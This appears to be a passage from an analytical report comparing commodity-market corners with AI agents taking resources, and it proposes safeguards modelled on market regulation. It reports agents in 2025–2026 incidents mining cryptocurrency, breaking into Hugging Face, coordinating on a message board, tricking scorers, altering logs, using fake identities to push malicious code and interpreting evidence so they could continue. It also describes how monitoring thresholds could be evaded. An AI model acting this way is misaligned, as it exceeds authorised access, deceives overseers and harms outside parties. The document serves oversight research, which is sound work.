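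*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open. For example, suppose an agent must choose between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that leads to a choice of three. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. The theorems extend this kind of counting to larger environments. Having money and computing power usually keeps options open, and being shut down closes them off.

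However, developers train an agent towards particular behaviour rather than picking its goal at random, and the trained agent may not pursue any goal as consistently as the theorems assume. Turner himself has since warned against using them to predict what trained systems will do. The theorems therefore cannot establish how often real agents will take resources. Even so, an agent stuck on a hard task may find that extra access would help with that task, whatever goals other agents have.

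### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduced ROME, a coding agent from developers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns rewards is strengthened. ROME worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it could reach.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. Other traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital currency. The developers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

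To find the source, they compared the times of the firewall's alarms with their training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused the traffic. The task instructions did not include these actions, and the tasks did not require them.

The agent diverted graphics processors from training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the developers' costs. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have given someone remote access despite the firewall.

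The firewall and the training logs are separate records, so there is good evidence that the agent did these things. Why it did them is less clear. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that the mining was a means to something else, but they don't mention anything the agent could have used the currency for.

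A flaw in the training reward could explain the mining, even if the agent had no drive to acquire resources. If the reward depends only on passing a coding task's tests, an agent that starts a mining program during the task and then passes still receives the full reward. Training may then reinforce everything the agent did, including the mining. The agent could have picked up the idea of mining from code and text in its training data. *Let It Flow* warns elsewhere that faulty tests can teach an agent to exploit weaknesses in its evaluator instead of solving the task.

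The reward explanation is simpler, but the developers do not report enough to settle the matter. They do not say whether the mining became more common during training, whether those episodes earned rewards, or where the currency went. They also give no dates or figures for the computing power lost.

An agent that mines because of an accident of training has no reason to hide it, and ROME's traffic was conspicuous enough for an ordinary firewall to catch. An agent that needed the processors for its own purpose would have a reason to hide its mining, and so could be harder to detect.

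### Credentials on a message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had not meant to give them internet access.

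According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal service asking whether other agents had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet, and they shared it on the board. A month later, they had administrator-level control of the service.

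OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 after heavy agent activity crashed it, and later rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had a new message board. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Over the next three days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took more credentials, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories. They also stored some of what they took in another company's customer account, which they had entered with a leaked credential.

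Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. According to the summary of their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

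Most of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by cheating. They thought the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, but it did not, so the attack gained them nothing. Many were also working on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

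The behavior described so far fits the modest argument, in which agents take access because it might help with their current task. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This is the closest example in the 2026 disclosures to what Omohundro predicted.

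Training had probably encouraged this. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. A flawed reward and an interest in resources can both explain what the agents did, because training that rewards agents for getting answers by any route also teaches them that access is useful.

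Some agents read the board and declined to take part, one because the activity was "clearly unethical". OpenAI also notes that the main model was an internal prototype it never intended to release.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before it disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI had paused a model before its release because the model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

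### Real companies in a simulated exercise

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four cases in its own records. In each, Anthropic had asked Claude to retrieve hidden data in a fictional hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes seven runs of the exercises, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

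Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to publish a harmful software package, but it needed an account to do so, and the account required an email address, which required a phone number. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

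This is a clear example of an agent looking for money as a means to an end, but a limited one, because the model sought the money for a single purchase and stopped looking once it found a free alternative.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An internal research model entered other parties' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same exercise, so its stopping may have been luck.

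In July Anthropic described the cases then known as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation for the most serious case. Copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company still maintained that none of the models had pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise, and that these behaviours were unlikely in ordinary use.

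### False identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

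In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

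An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts.

AISI accepts part of the blame, because errors in some task instructions made success within the rules seem impossible to the agent, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions.

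### Taking, hiding and accumulating

A cornerer takes a large position, hides it and holds it until short sellers must pay his price. An AI agent can take resources, hide them or hold on to them without doing the other two, and the evidence for each is different.

| Case | Taking | Hiding | Accumulating over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Processors and an outside connection | None reported | Mining recurred, but no sign of savings |
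| OpenAI's agents | Credentials, internet access and control of servers | Mostly from the automatic scorer | Yes, for weeks and across many agents |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Credentials and access to real systems | None found | No sign of it beyond single runs |
| AISI's test | Online accounts | Fake identities and edited activity | Later agents reused accounts, within four days |

In all four cases, agents took resources without permission. The clearest example of concealment from people was in AISI's test, where the agent used false names and changed its own record. OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify records, but mainly to fool the scorer, and they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts showed false results for commands, although Greenblatt describes the ones investigators saw as tests that were easy to notice. The agents altered some logs,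 but not those the transcripts were based on.

An agent can also mislead people without hiding anything. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Hamanaka's supply contracts similarly provided anyone who asked with an innocent explanation for his visible copper activity.

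Accumulation is clearest in the OpenAI case. On July 19, agents running on a different model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. When staff cleaned up the next day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

The owner of such a stock is hard to define. The Hunts divided one fortune among many accounts, whereas these agents had separate tasks and pooled what they found. Someone who checked the agents one at a time would have seen only a credential or two and a few messages for each.

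None of these accounts describes an agent secretly building up resources over a long period for a goal unrelated to its task, which would be the closest equivalent of a corner. Agents did carry out each of the steps involved, but mostly in separate cases and under test conditions that encouraged hacking.

### How long detection took

The documents allow full dates for only two cases.

| | Accumulation began | First credible warning | Size and owner known | Effective action |
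|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | No date given | Firewall alarm, no date given | No date given | No date given |
| OpenAI's agents | May 12, 2026 | Late May | July 20 | July 20 |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 case | January 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 | None during the run |
| AISI's test | July 25, 2026 | July 28 | July 28; full review took days | July 28, within about an hour |

OpenAI's detection lag was almost ten weeks, eight of them after the first warning. In late May an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the crash in early July, the leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been communicating, so they fixed the security holes and let testing resume.

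The last part of the delay was in finding out who owned the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19 another alarm led OpenAI's staff to the outside account that the agents had used for storage, where they found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI stopped the test and began containment that same day, July 20, and by July 25 it had ended all use of the main model.

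The detection lag could instead be measured from July 8, when the activity that led to the attack began. It would then be 12 days, but this measure would leave out the warnings that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs should have triggered a faster response.

AISI was much quicker. Its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, found the harmful code within minutes and shut everything down. The detection lag was about three days and the response lag about an hour. Staff didn't need to weigh their suspicion for weeks, because an attack on a real software project was plainly outside the test. AISI still thinks it could have done better, because the alarm came from general monitoring rather than a system built to watch the agents as they worked.

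The Opus 4.6 case went undetected for about seven months, the longest known lag. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that contained this case. Staff came across that set while preparing records for METR. By the time they found the incident, the run was long over.

Ordinary security tools raised an alarm in three of the four cases, much as routine position reports did in several American markets. Those tools monitor network traffic and accounts, so they would be less likely to detect an agent that misused only resources it could already access.

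### How often agents do it

Few published figures measure the taking of resources by itself. Most count any harmful or forbidden action, and they vary enormously with the test.

In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or about 3 per cent. The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 combined runs.

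Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. This was a large improvement within a few months, although the test was designed to elicit such actions.

An agent's setup matters as much as its model. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.

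Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no cases as serious as the four already known. This suggests that serious incidents are very rare across Anthropic's work. But the filter selected for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that misused processors or files without going online.

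Tests may also understate or overstate what agents would do outside them, because many models suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 case, the two newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better if real people could be harmed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test and asked Mythos 5 directly about its targets. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. What an agent says it believes is therefore weak evidence of what it will do, just as a trader's stated purpose was in the silver and copper cases.

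## Which market safeguards would work on AI agents

Market regulators could rarely rely on what traders said about their plans, so most of their safeguards depend on what a trader holds and who the trader is. Each safeguard has a possible counterpart for AI agents, and some already exist, usually because companies needed them for billing or security.

| Market safeguard | Counterpart for AI agents | In use in 2026? |
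|---|---|---|
| Large-trader reports | Records of the computing, money and credentials agents use | Companies keep many such records, but apparently no rule makes them report totals |
| Account identification | Agent identifiers and cloud customer checks | Early standards and registers; a US export rule |
| Aggregation | Totals per responsible person, model or group | In the US export rule, for a different purpose |
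| Hedge exemptions | Checks of an agent's stated need | Ordinary permission systems, which rarely test the reason given |
| Position limits | Quotas | Yes, set by cloud companies and developers |
| Special call | Audit rights | Partly, and often voluntary |
| Margin | A cost that rises with the amount held | Proposals only |

### Usage reports and 200 small agents

Cloud companies meter processor time to bill for it, and developers log much of what their agents run. A rule that turned these records into something like large-trader reports would have to specify who reports, who receives the reports and how much use triggers one.

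Suppose a company must report any agent that uses more than 10 processor-hours in a day. If 200 agents each use 9 hours, the company doesn't have to report any of those 1,800 hours. Arthur Cutten hid his grain in the same way, by spreading it across 32 accounts, but anyone running an agent can copy it in moments. Halving the threshold to 5 hours would achieve little, because 400 agents could use 4.5 hours each and reach the same total.

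The agents' hours have to be added together, and the total depends on how the agents are grouped. Suppose the 200 agents all run on the same model, work for one company and are spread evenly over four cloud providers.

| Hours added up by | Total | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 9 | Nothing, because no agent is reportable |
| Customer, at one provider | 450 | A quarter of the company's use |
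| Customer, at all four providers | 1,800 | All of the company's use |
| Model, at all four providers | 1,800 plus every other customer's use | Very little, if the model is popular |

Totalling each customer's resources across providers is the most useful of these safeguards, but it requires competing providers to recognise when they share a customer. The banks that dealt with Archegos and the nickel producer never managed this before the crises.

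Stolen resources are harder to find this way because they appear in the records as the victim's own use. ROME mined cryptocurrency on processors that its developers had assigned to training, so a usage report would have shown an ordinary training run. Investigators can find such theft by comparing two sets of records, as ROME's developers did with firewall alarms and training logs. If a provider's meter shows 2,000 hours and the logs of assigned tasks account for only 1,700, someone should investigate the other 300.

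Credentials also have no standard unit, so a count of them would mean little. One password may open an empty test account, while another opens a company's entire network. A better report would list what each credential gives access to, starting with any administrator accounts that agents have created. A daily list of new administrator accounts would probably have alerted OpenAI sooner.

### Who an agent belongs to

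*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of identification that such totals would need. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. Identity binding links that copy, or its actions, to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. An ID could also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates. The tokens agents now use to log in to online services cannot do this or link an agent's activity across services.

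Governments have started work on both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a US standards initiative, a Singaporean framework that extends identity management to agents, and Chinese guidance that calls for a central platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. But *AI Identity* (2026), an April survey, found no US federal law on AI identity and no technical standard that covers the whole process by which a person delegates a task to an agent. According to *Binding Agent ID* (2025), existing systems can show that an agent is genuine and where to find it, but they do not tie it to a human who would be liable for its actions.

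The European Union's register of AI systems has a similar gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the register records a system and its provider but does not make the system comply with that record while it runs. The register also leaves out agents that fall outside the law's list of high-risk uses, as most agents probably do.

An agent that takes things without permission might not show its own ID. In the 2026 incidents, agents used other people's credentials and invented false identities. *How to Count AIs* (2026) therefore proposes requiring agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and requiring businesses to check the registration, much as banks check their customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

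Checking agents' IDs could work well for sellers of computing power and for payment companies, which already need to know who is paying. Free services, such as the email provider that Claude Mythos 5 used, have less reason to check. A business must also recognise that it is dealing with an agent, and Chan and colleagues note that the usual tests for telling people from software are unreliable. IDs would therefore be more useful for holding owners responsible for registered agents than for detecting an agent that was using a stolen identity.

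Another objection is privacy, since a log of everything a person's agent does also records much of what the person does. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese national system designed to address this. Only a legally authorised authority can find out who is behind an agent, and businesses cannot. The CFTC similarly keeps traders' positions confidential. But such a system protects only people who trust that authority, and it could recreate the Wiscope problem if a regulator in one country needed a name held in another.

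### Customer checks at cloud companies

A cloud company can also identify the customer who rents the machines instead of the agent that runs on them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested that providers verify large customers, ask what the computing is for, and share information with each other to catch evasion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) added that regulators should inspect the providers' records and that there should be a cap on computing for unverified customers.

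The closest rule in force is a US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It concerns China and a few other places and does not address AI agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around chip export limits by renting the chips in third countries. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing such customers with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed.

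The rule adds up computing across linked data centres and takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Officials could not combine Amaranth's gas positions in this way in 2006. The rule's effect will depend heavily on which data centres count as linked, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on this.

A customer check may not stop a misbehaving agent, because the customer may be legitimate. In each of the incidents of 2025 and 2026, the agents started out on systems that a developer or tester was entitled to use. A check would have correctly identified Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic or the British government, and approved them. It would be more useful after an attack. A verified customer name might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner who was behind the July break-in. Customer checks could also stop an agent that tried to rent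 machines by itself with stolen payment details.

### Agents that work together

Totals per owner have limited use inside a large developer because every agent there has the same owner. OpenAI's agents would all have counted towards one enormous total that also included the company's ordinary work. Finding the group that attacked Hugging Face required asking which agents were sharing information.

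In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose monitoring for such groups. They think very capable AI might first emerge from many limited agents working together, and they want software to map which agents interact and flag small clusters that exchange a lot of information for a long time. Their safeguards are meant for large future networks of agents, but a group of about 1,200 agents using one message board is the sort of cluster they describe.

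Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by watching the market. But agents that run on the same model and do similar work may behave alike without coordinating, much as the Huddlestons' silver trades merely resembled the conspirators'.

Common ownership and shared resources are better reasons to combine agents' resource use than similar behaviour. If 200 agents use the same stolen password or the same storage account, their computing hours should be counted together, whatever each agent was trying to do. A US court took a similar approach to the Hunt family's soybean accounts.

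### Checking what an agent says it needs

Like a trader seeking a hedge exemption, an agent could ask for more computing, money or access and explain why its task requires it. Companies already restrict what software may do according to its role. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents register roles such as "data analyst", which would determine the databases and tools they can use. The 2023 proposal on cloud customers suggested comparing a customer's stated purpose with its actual pattern of use.

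Market history gives good reason to doubt such explanations. Hamanaka had signed contracts to support his story, and Ferruzzi kept its hedge exemption until the last day of trading in May. An agent can also write a plausible justification with very little effort. If it submits hundreds of requests a day, human reviewers may start approving them without much thought.

Tracing where the goods went exposed false hedges, and the same check works on agents. If an agent asks for 500 processor-hours to test a program and the tests use 120, it has to explain the other 380 or lose them. A developer can also rerun the task with a smaller allowance. If the second run succeeds with 150 hours, the original request was more than three times what the task required. The CFTC could not test how Ferruzzi's soybean plants would have managed with a smaller futures position.

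This test takes few resources for a short task but many for one that runs for weeks, so developers would probably have to use it on only a sample of tasks. It also shows only that an agent asked for too much, which could be due to wasteful programming rather than hoarding.

### Quotas

Quotas, the counterpart of position limits, are the best established of these safeguards. Cloud providers already limit how many machines a customer may rent, and many online services limit how often a program may send requests. Quotas are also easier to enforce than position limits. The CFTC had to go to court to enforce the soybean limit against the Hunts, but a server can refuse to start work that would exceed a quota.

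Tomašev and colleagues suggest quotas that tighten when monitoring software detects trouble, such as one group monopolising computing power or an agent creating new agents unusually quickly. The first response might be to slow the agents down or charge them more per transaction. A more serious alarm could pause all non-essential activity until someone works out what happened. Like position limits, these measures do not require proof of what the agents intended.

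An agent that reaches its quota might take resources from somewhere else, as Amaranth did when it moved to ICE. Many of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were working on tasks that seemed impossible, and a tight quota could make more tasks seem impossible. Letting agents give up on a task might reduce the problem. One of Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

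Whoever sets the quota must also make sure the agents can't change it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a shared service, and an administrator can often change the limits. A quota enforced by an outside cloud provider would be safer than one enforced on a machine the agents already control.

### Audits in place of the special call

The nearest counterpart of the special call is a right to inspect a developer's records of its agents. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, partly provides this. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that under the law companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain powers to verify what the companies say. They think California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

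California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law covers disasters, which the National Law Review describes as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Large-trader reports, by contrast, are triggered by size, so a trader has to file one before doing any harm. A comparable rule for agents would require a report when an agent obtained unauthorised administrator access, even if nobody had yet lost anything. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

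Some developers offer access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how well the company oversees its agents' actions and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The CFTC never had that much access inside a trading firm, but a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

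Auditors can also fail at their job. Chan and colleagues cite evidence on TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from a certificate. The same could happen with AI agents if developers choose and pay whoever certifies them.

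Officials also use the special call to make sure the trader knows they are watching, according to Mielke's article for the LBMA. This may be counterproductive with agents, because many models already suspect they are being tested, and one that behaves well only under observation would pass an announced inspection. Auditors would learn more from logs of ordinary work, which they can read without alerting the agent.

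### Making resources expensive to hold

To imitate margin, developers or cloud companies could charge more per hour as total use rises. Suppose the first 500 processor-hours cost $2 each, the next 500 cost $3 each, and the price rises by another $1 for every further 500. The 1,800 hours in the earlier example would then cost $6,000 instead of $3,600. But if the provider bills the 200 agents separately, each pays the lowest price for its 9 hours, and the total is $3,600 again. So the provider has to add up the agents' hours for a rising price to work, just as it does for a reporting threshold.

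Tomašev and colleagues propose several charges of this kind, including small taxes on transactions between agents and a tax on excessive accumulation of computing power. They also propose requiring agents to deposit money before taking on high-stakes tasks, which the agents would lose if they caused harm through malice or negligence. A deposit is closer to margin than a tax is, because an agent that causes no such harm gets it back.

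The Hunts paid higher margins out of their gains. An agent that mined cryptocurrency and rented more processors with the proceeds could finance itself the same way, though there is no sign that ROME did. An agent that steals resources pays nothing, since the victim gets the bill. The charge might still give the victim a reason to investigate, because a bill that rises faster than use is hard to overlook. But the charge is probably the weakest of the seven counterparts as a restraint on the agent itself.

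*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents might trade with one another in a separate currency, partly insulated from ordinary money, mainly to keep a crash among agents from spreading to the wider economy. The currency could also make hoarding easier to see, because agents would have to convert their savings to buy anything outside, and officials could watch where they did so. The separation can't be complete, because a market that never affected the real economy would be useless.

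### When a threshold stops tracking the risk

The 1938 limit on wheat positions relied on a study of the market in 1925, and AI changes much faster than the wheat trade did. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

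A rule that applied to one model at a time would have missed those models. California's law is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers developers, including any company that has trained even one model above the threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The state must also review the definitions every year, which is a considerable improvement on the wheat limit.

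The disclosure is a bigger problem for plans to monitor AI by watching large clusters of processors. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be dangerous or soon become so. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models had needed about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could cut this to a third. If he is right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, just short of California's definition.

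Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but no single measure is likely to stay reliable for long. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's agents learned to search for hidden files.

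All these thresholds describe how a developer made a model. An agent running on a small model can still collect passwords, and a thousand copies of it can use a lot of computing power. A threshold for detecting accumulation has to apply to what agents hold and use while they run.

### Signs that call for a response

Some warnings depend on how an agent behaves instead of how much it holds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies and lists seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI system. One is "unauthorized resource acquisition", which includes obtaining extra permissions or recruiting human help. Others include deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. The institute rates the overall situation from Level 0, where nobody has seen any of the signs, to Level 5, where controls have fundamentally failed.

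The incidents of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. Level 1 is for signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. The description of Level 4 includes three or more signs in one case and evidence of strategic concealment. In the British government's test, an agent took online accounts, deceived a software maintainer and edited its own record. The test setting made this Level 1, although the agent's behaviour was close to Level 4. The scale also doesn't measure quantity, so one borrowed password and a hundred stolen ones would count as the same sign.

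It could still be useful if an organisation decided in advance what each level required. At OpenAI, a written rule requiring a pause when a message board and forbidden internet access occurred together would have taken the decision away from on-call staff who knew only some of the facts.

### How agents differ from traders

A corner raises a public price and hurts other traders, who complain. If an agent uses its own developer's idle processors, no public price moves and no rival loses money. Thefts from other companies do produce complaints, as happened with Hugging Face, so outsiders will probably learn of those cases more often than of misuse inside a developer. Developers could recreate some of this pressure by charging each of their teams for computing, because a manager whose budget was shrinking for no clear reason would have a motive to complain.

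A cornerer eventually has to sell, usually at a loss, but an agent can use computing power directly and never needs a buyer. It can't store processor-hours, because unused hours are lost, but it can hoard access in the form of passwords, accounts and money, which have no natural expiry date. The CFTC concentrates its surveillance on futures contracts that are about to expire, when manipulation is easiest. Developers can create a similar deadline by making credentials expire every day. Most of an agent's old credentials would then be worthless, and its repeated requests for new ones would leave a record. However, one company's deadlines do not affect passwords issued by another.

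Traders can also fear fines and prison, though the market cases contain little evidence that penalties deterred them. A fine for an agent's conduct would fall on its owner, if the law made the owner liable. *AI Identity* found in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. But a developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, a remedy regulators never had for traders. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5 in the same simulated exercise.

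Agents act quickly, and there can be many of them. A daily report was fast enough for the Hunts' silver, which took months to accumulate, but it would be too slow for agents that can attack dozens of servers in three days. Only automatic controls can respond in time, but people may switch them off, as the LME's staff did with its price bands. Anyone who installs an automatic stop for agents has to make sure that night staff know its purpose and whom to call before overriding it.

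Developers' greatest advantage over market regulators is that they can record an agent's every command, stop it at any point, and run it again under different conditions. Nobody could test what Hamanaka would have done with less credit. The records contain far more than any broker's report, but people can read only a small fraction of them. The records also need protection, since some of OpenAI's agents altered logs.

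This advantage disappears when someone downloads a model and runs it privately, because the original developer then has no logs. Chan and colleagues warn that certifying developers and cloud companies may achieve little if many users modify and run their own agents. They suggest that online services set up separate channels for agents, which a service could slow down or suspend without shutting out its human customers. Services might attract agents to these channels by offering faster access. An agent could still avoid attention by using the ordinary website and passing for a person.
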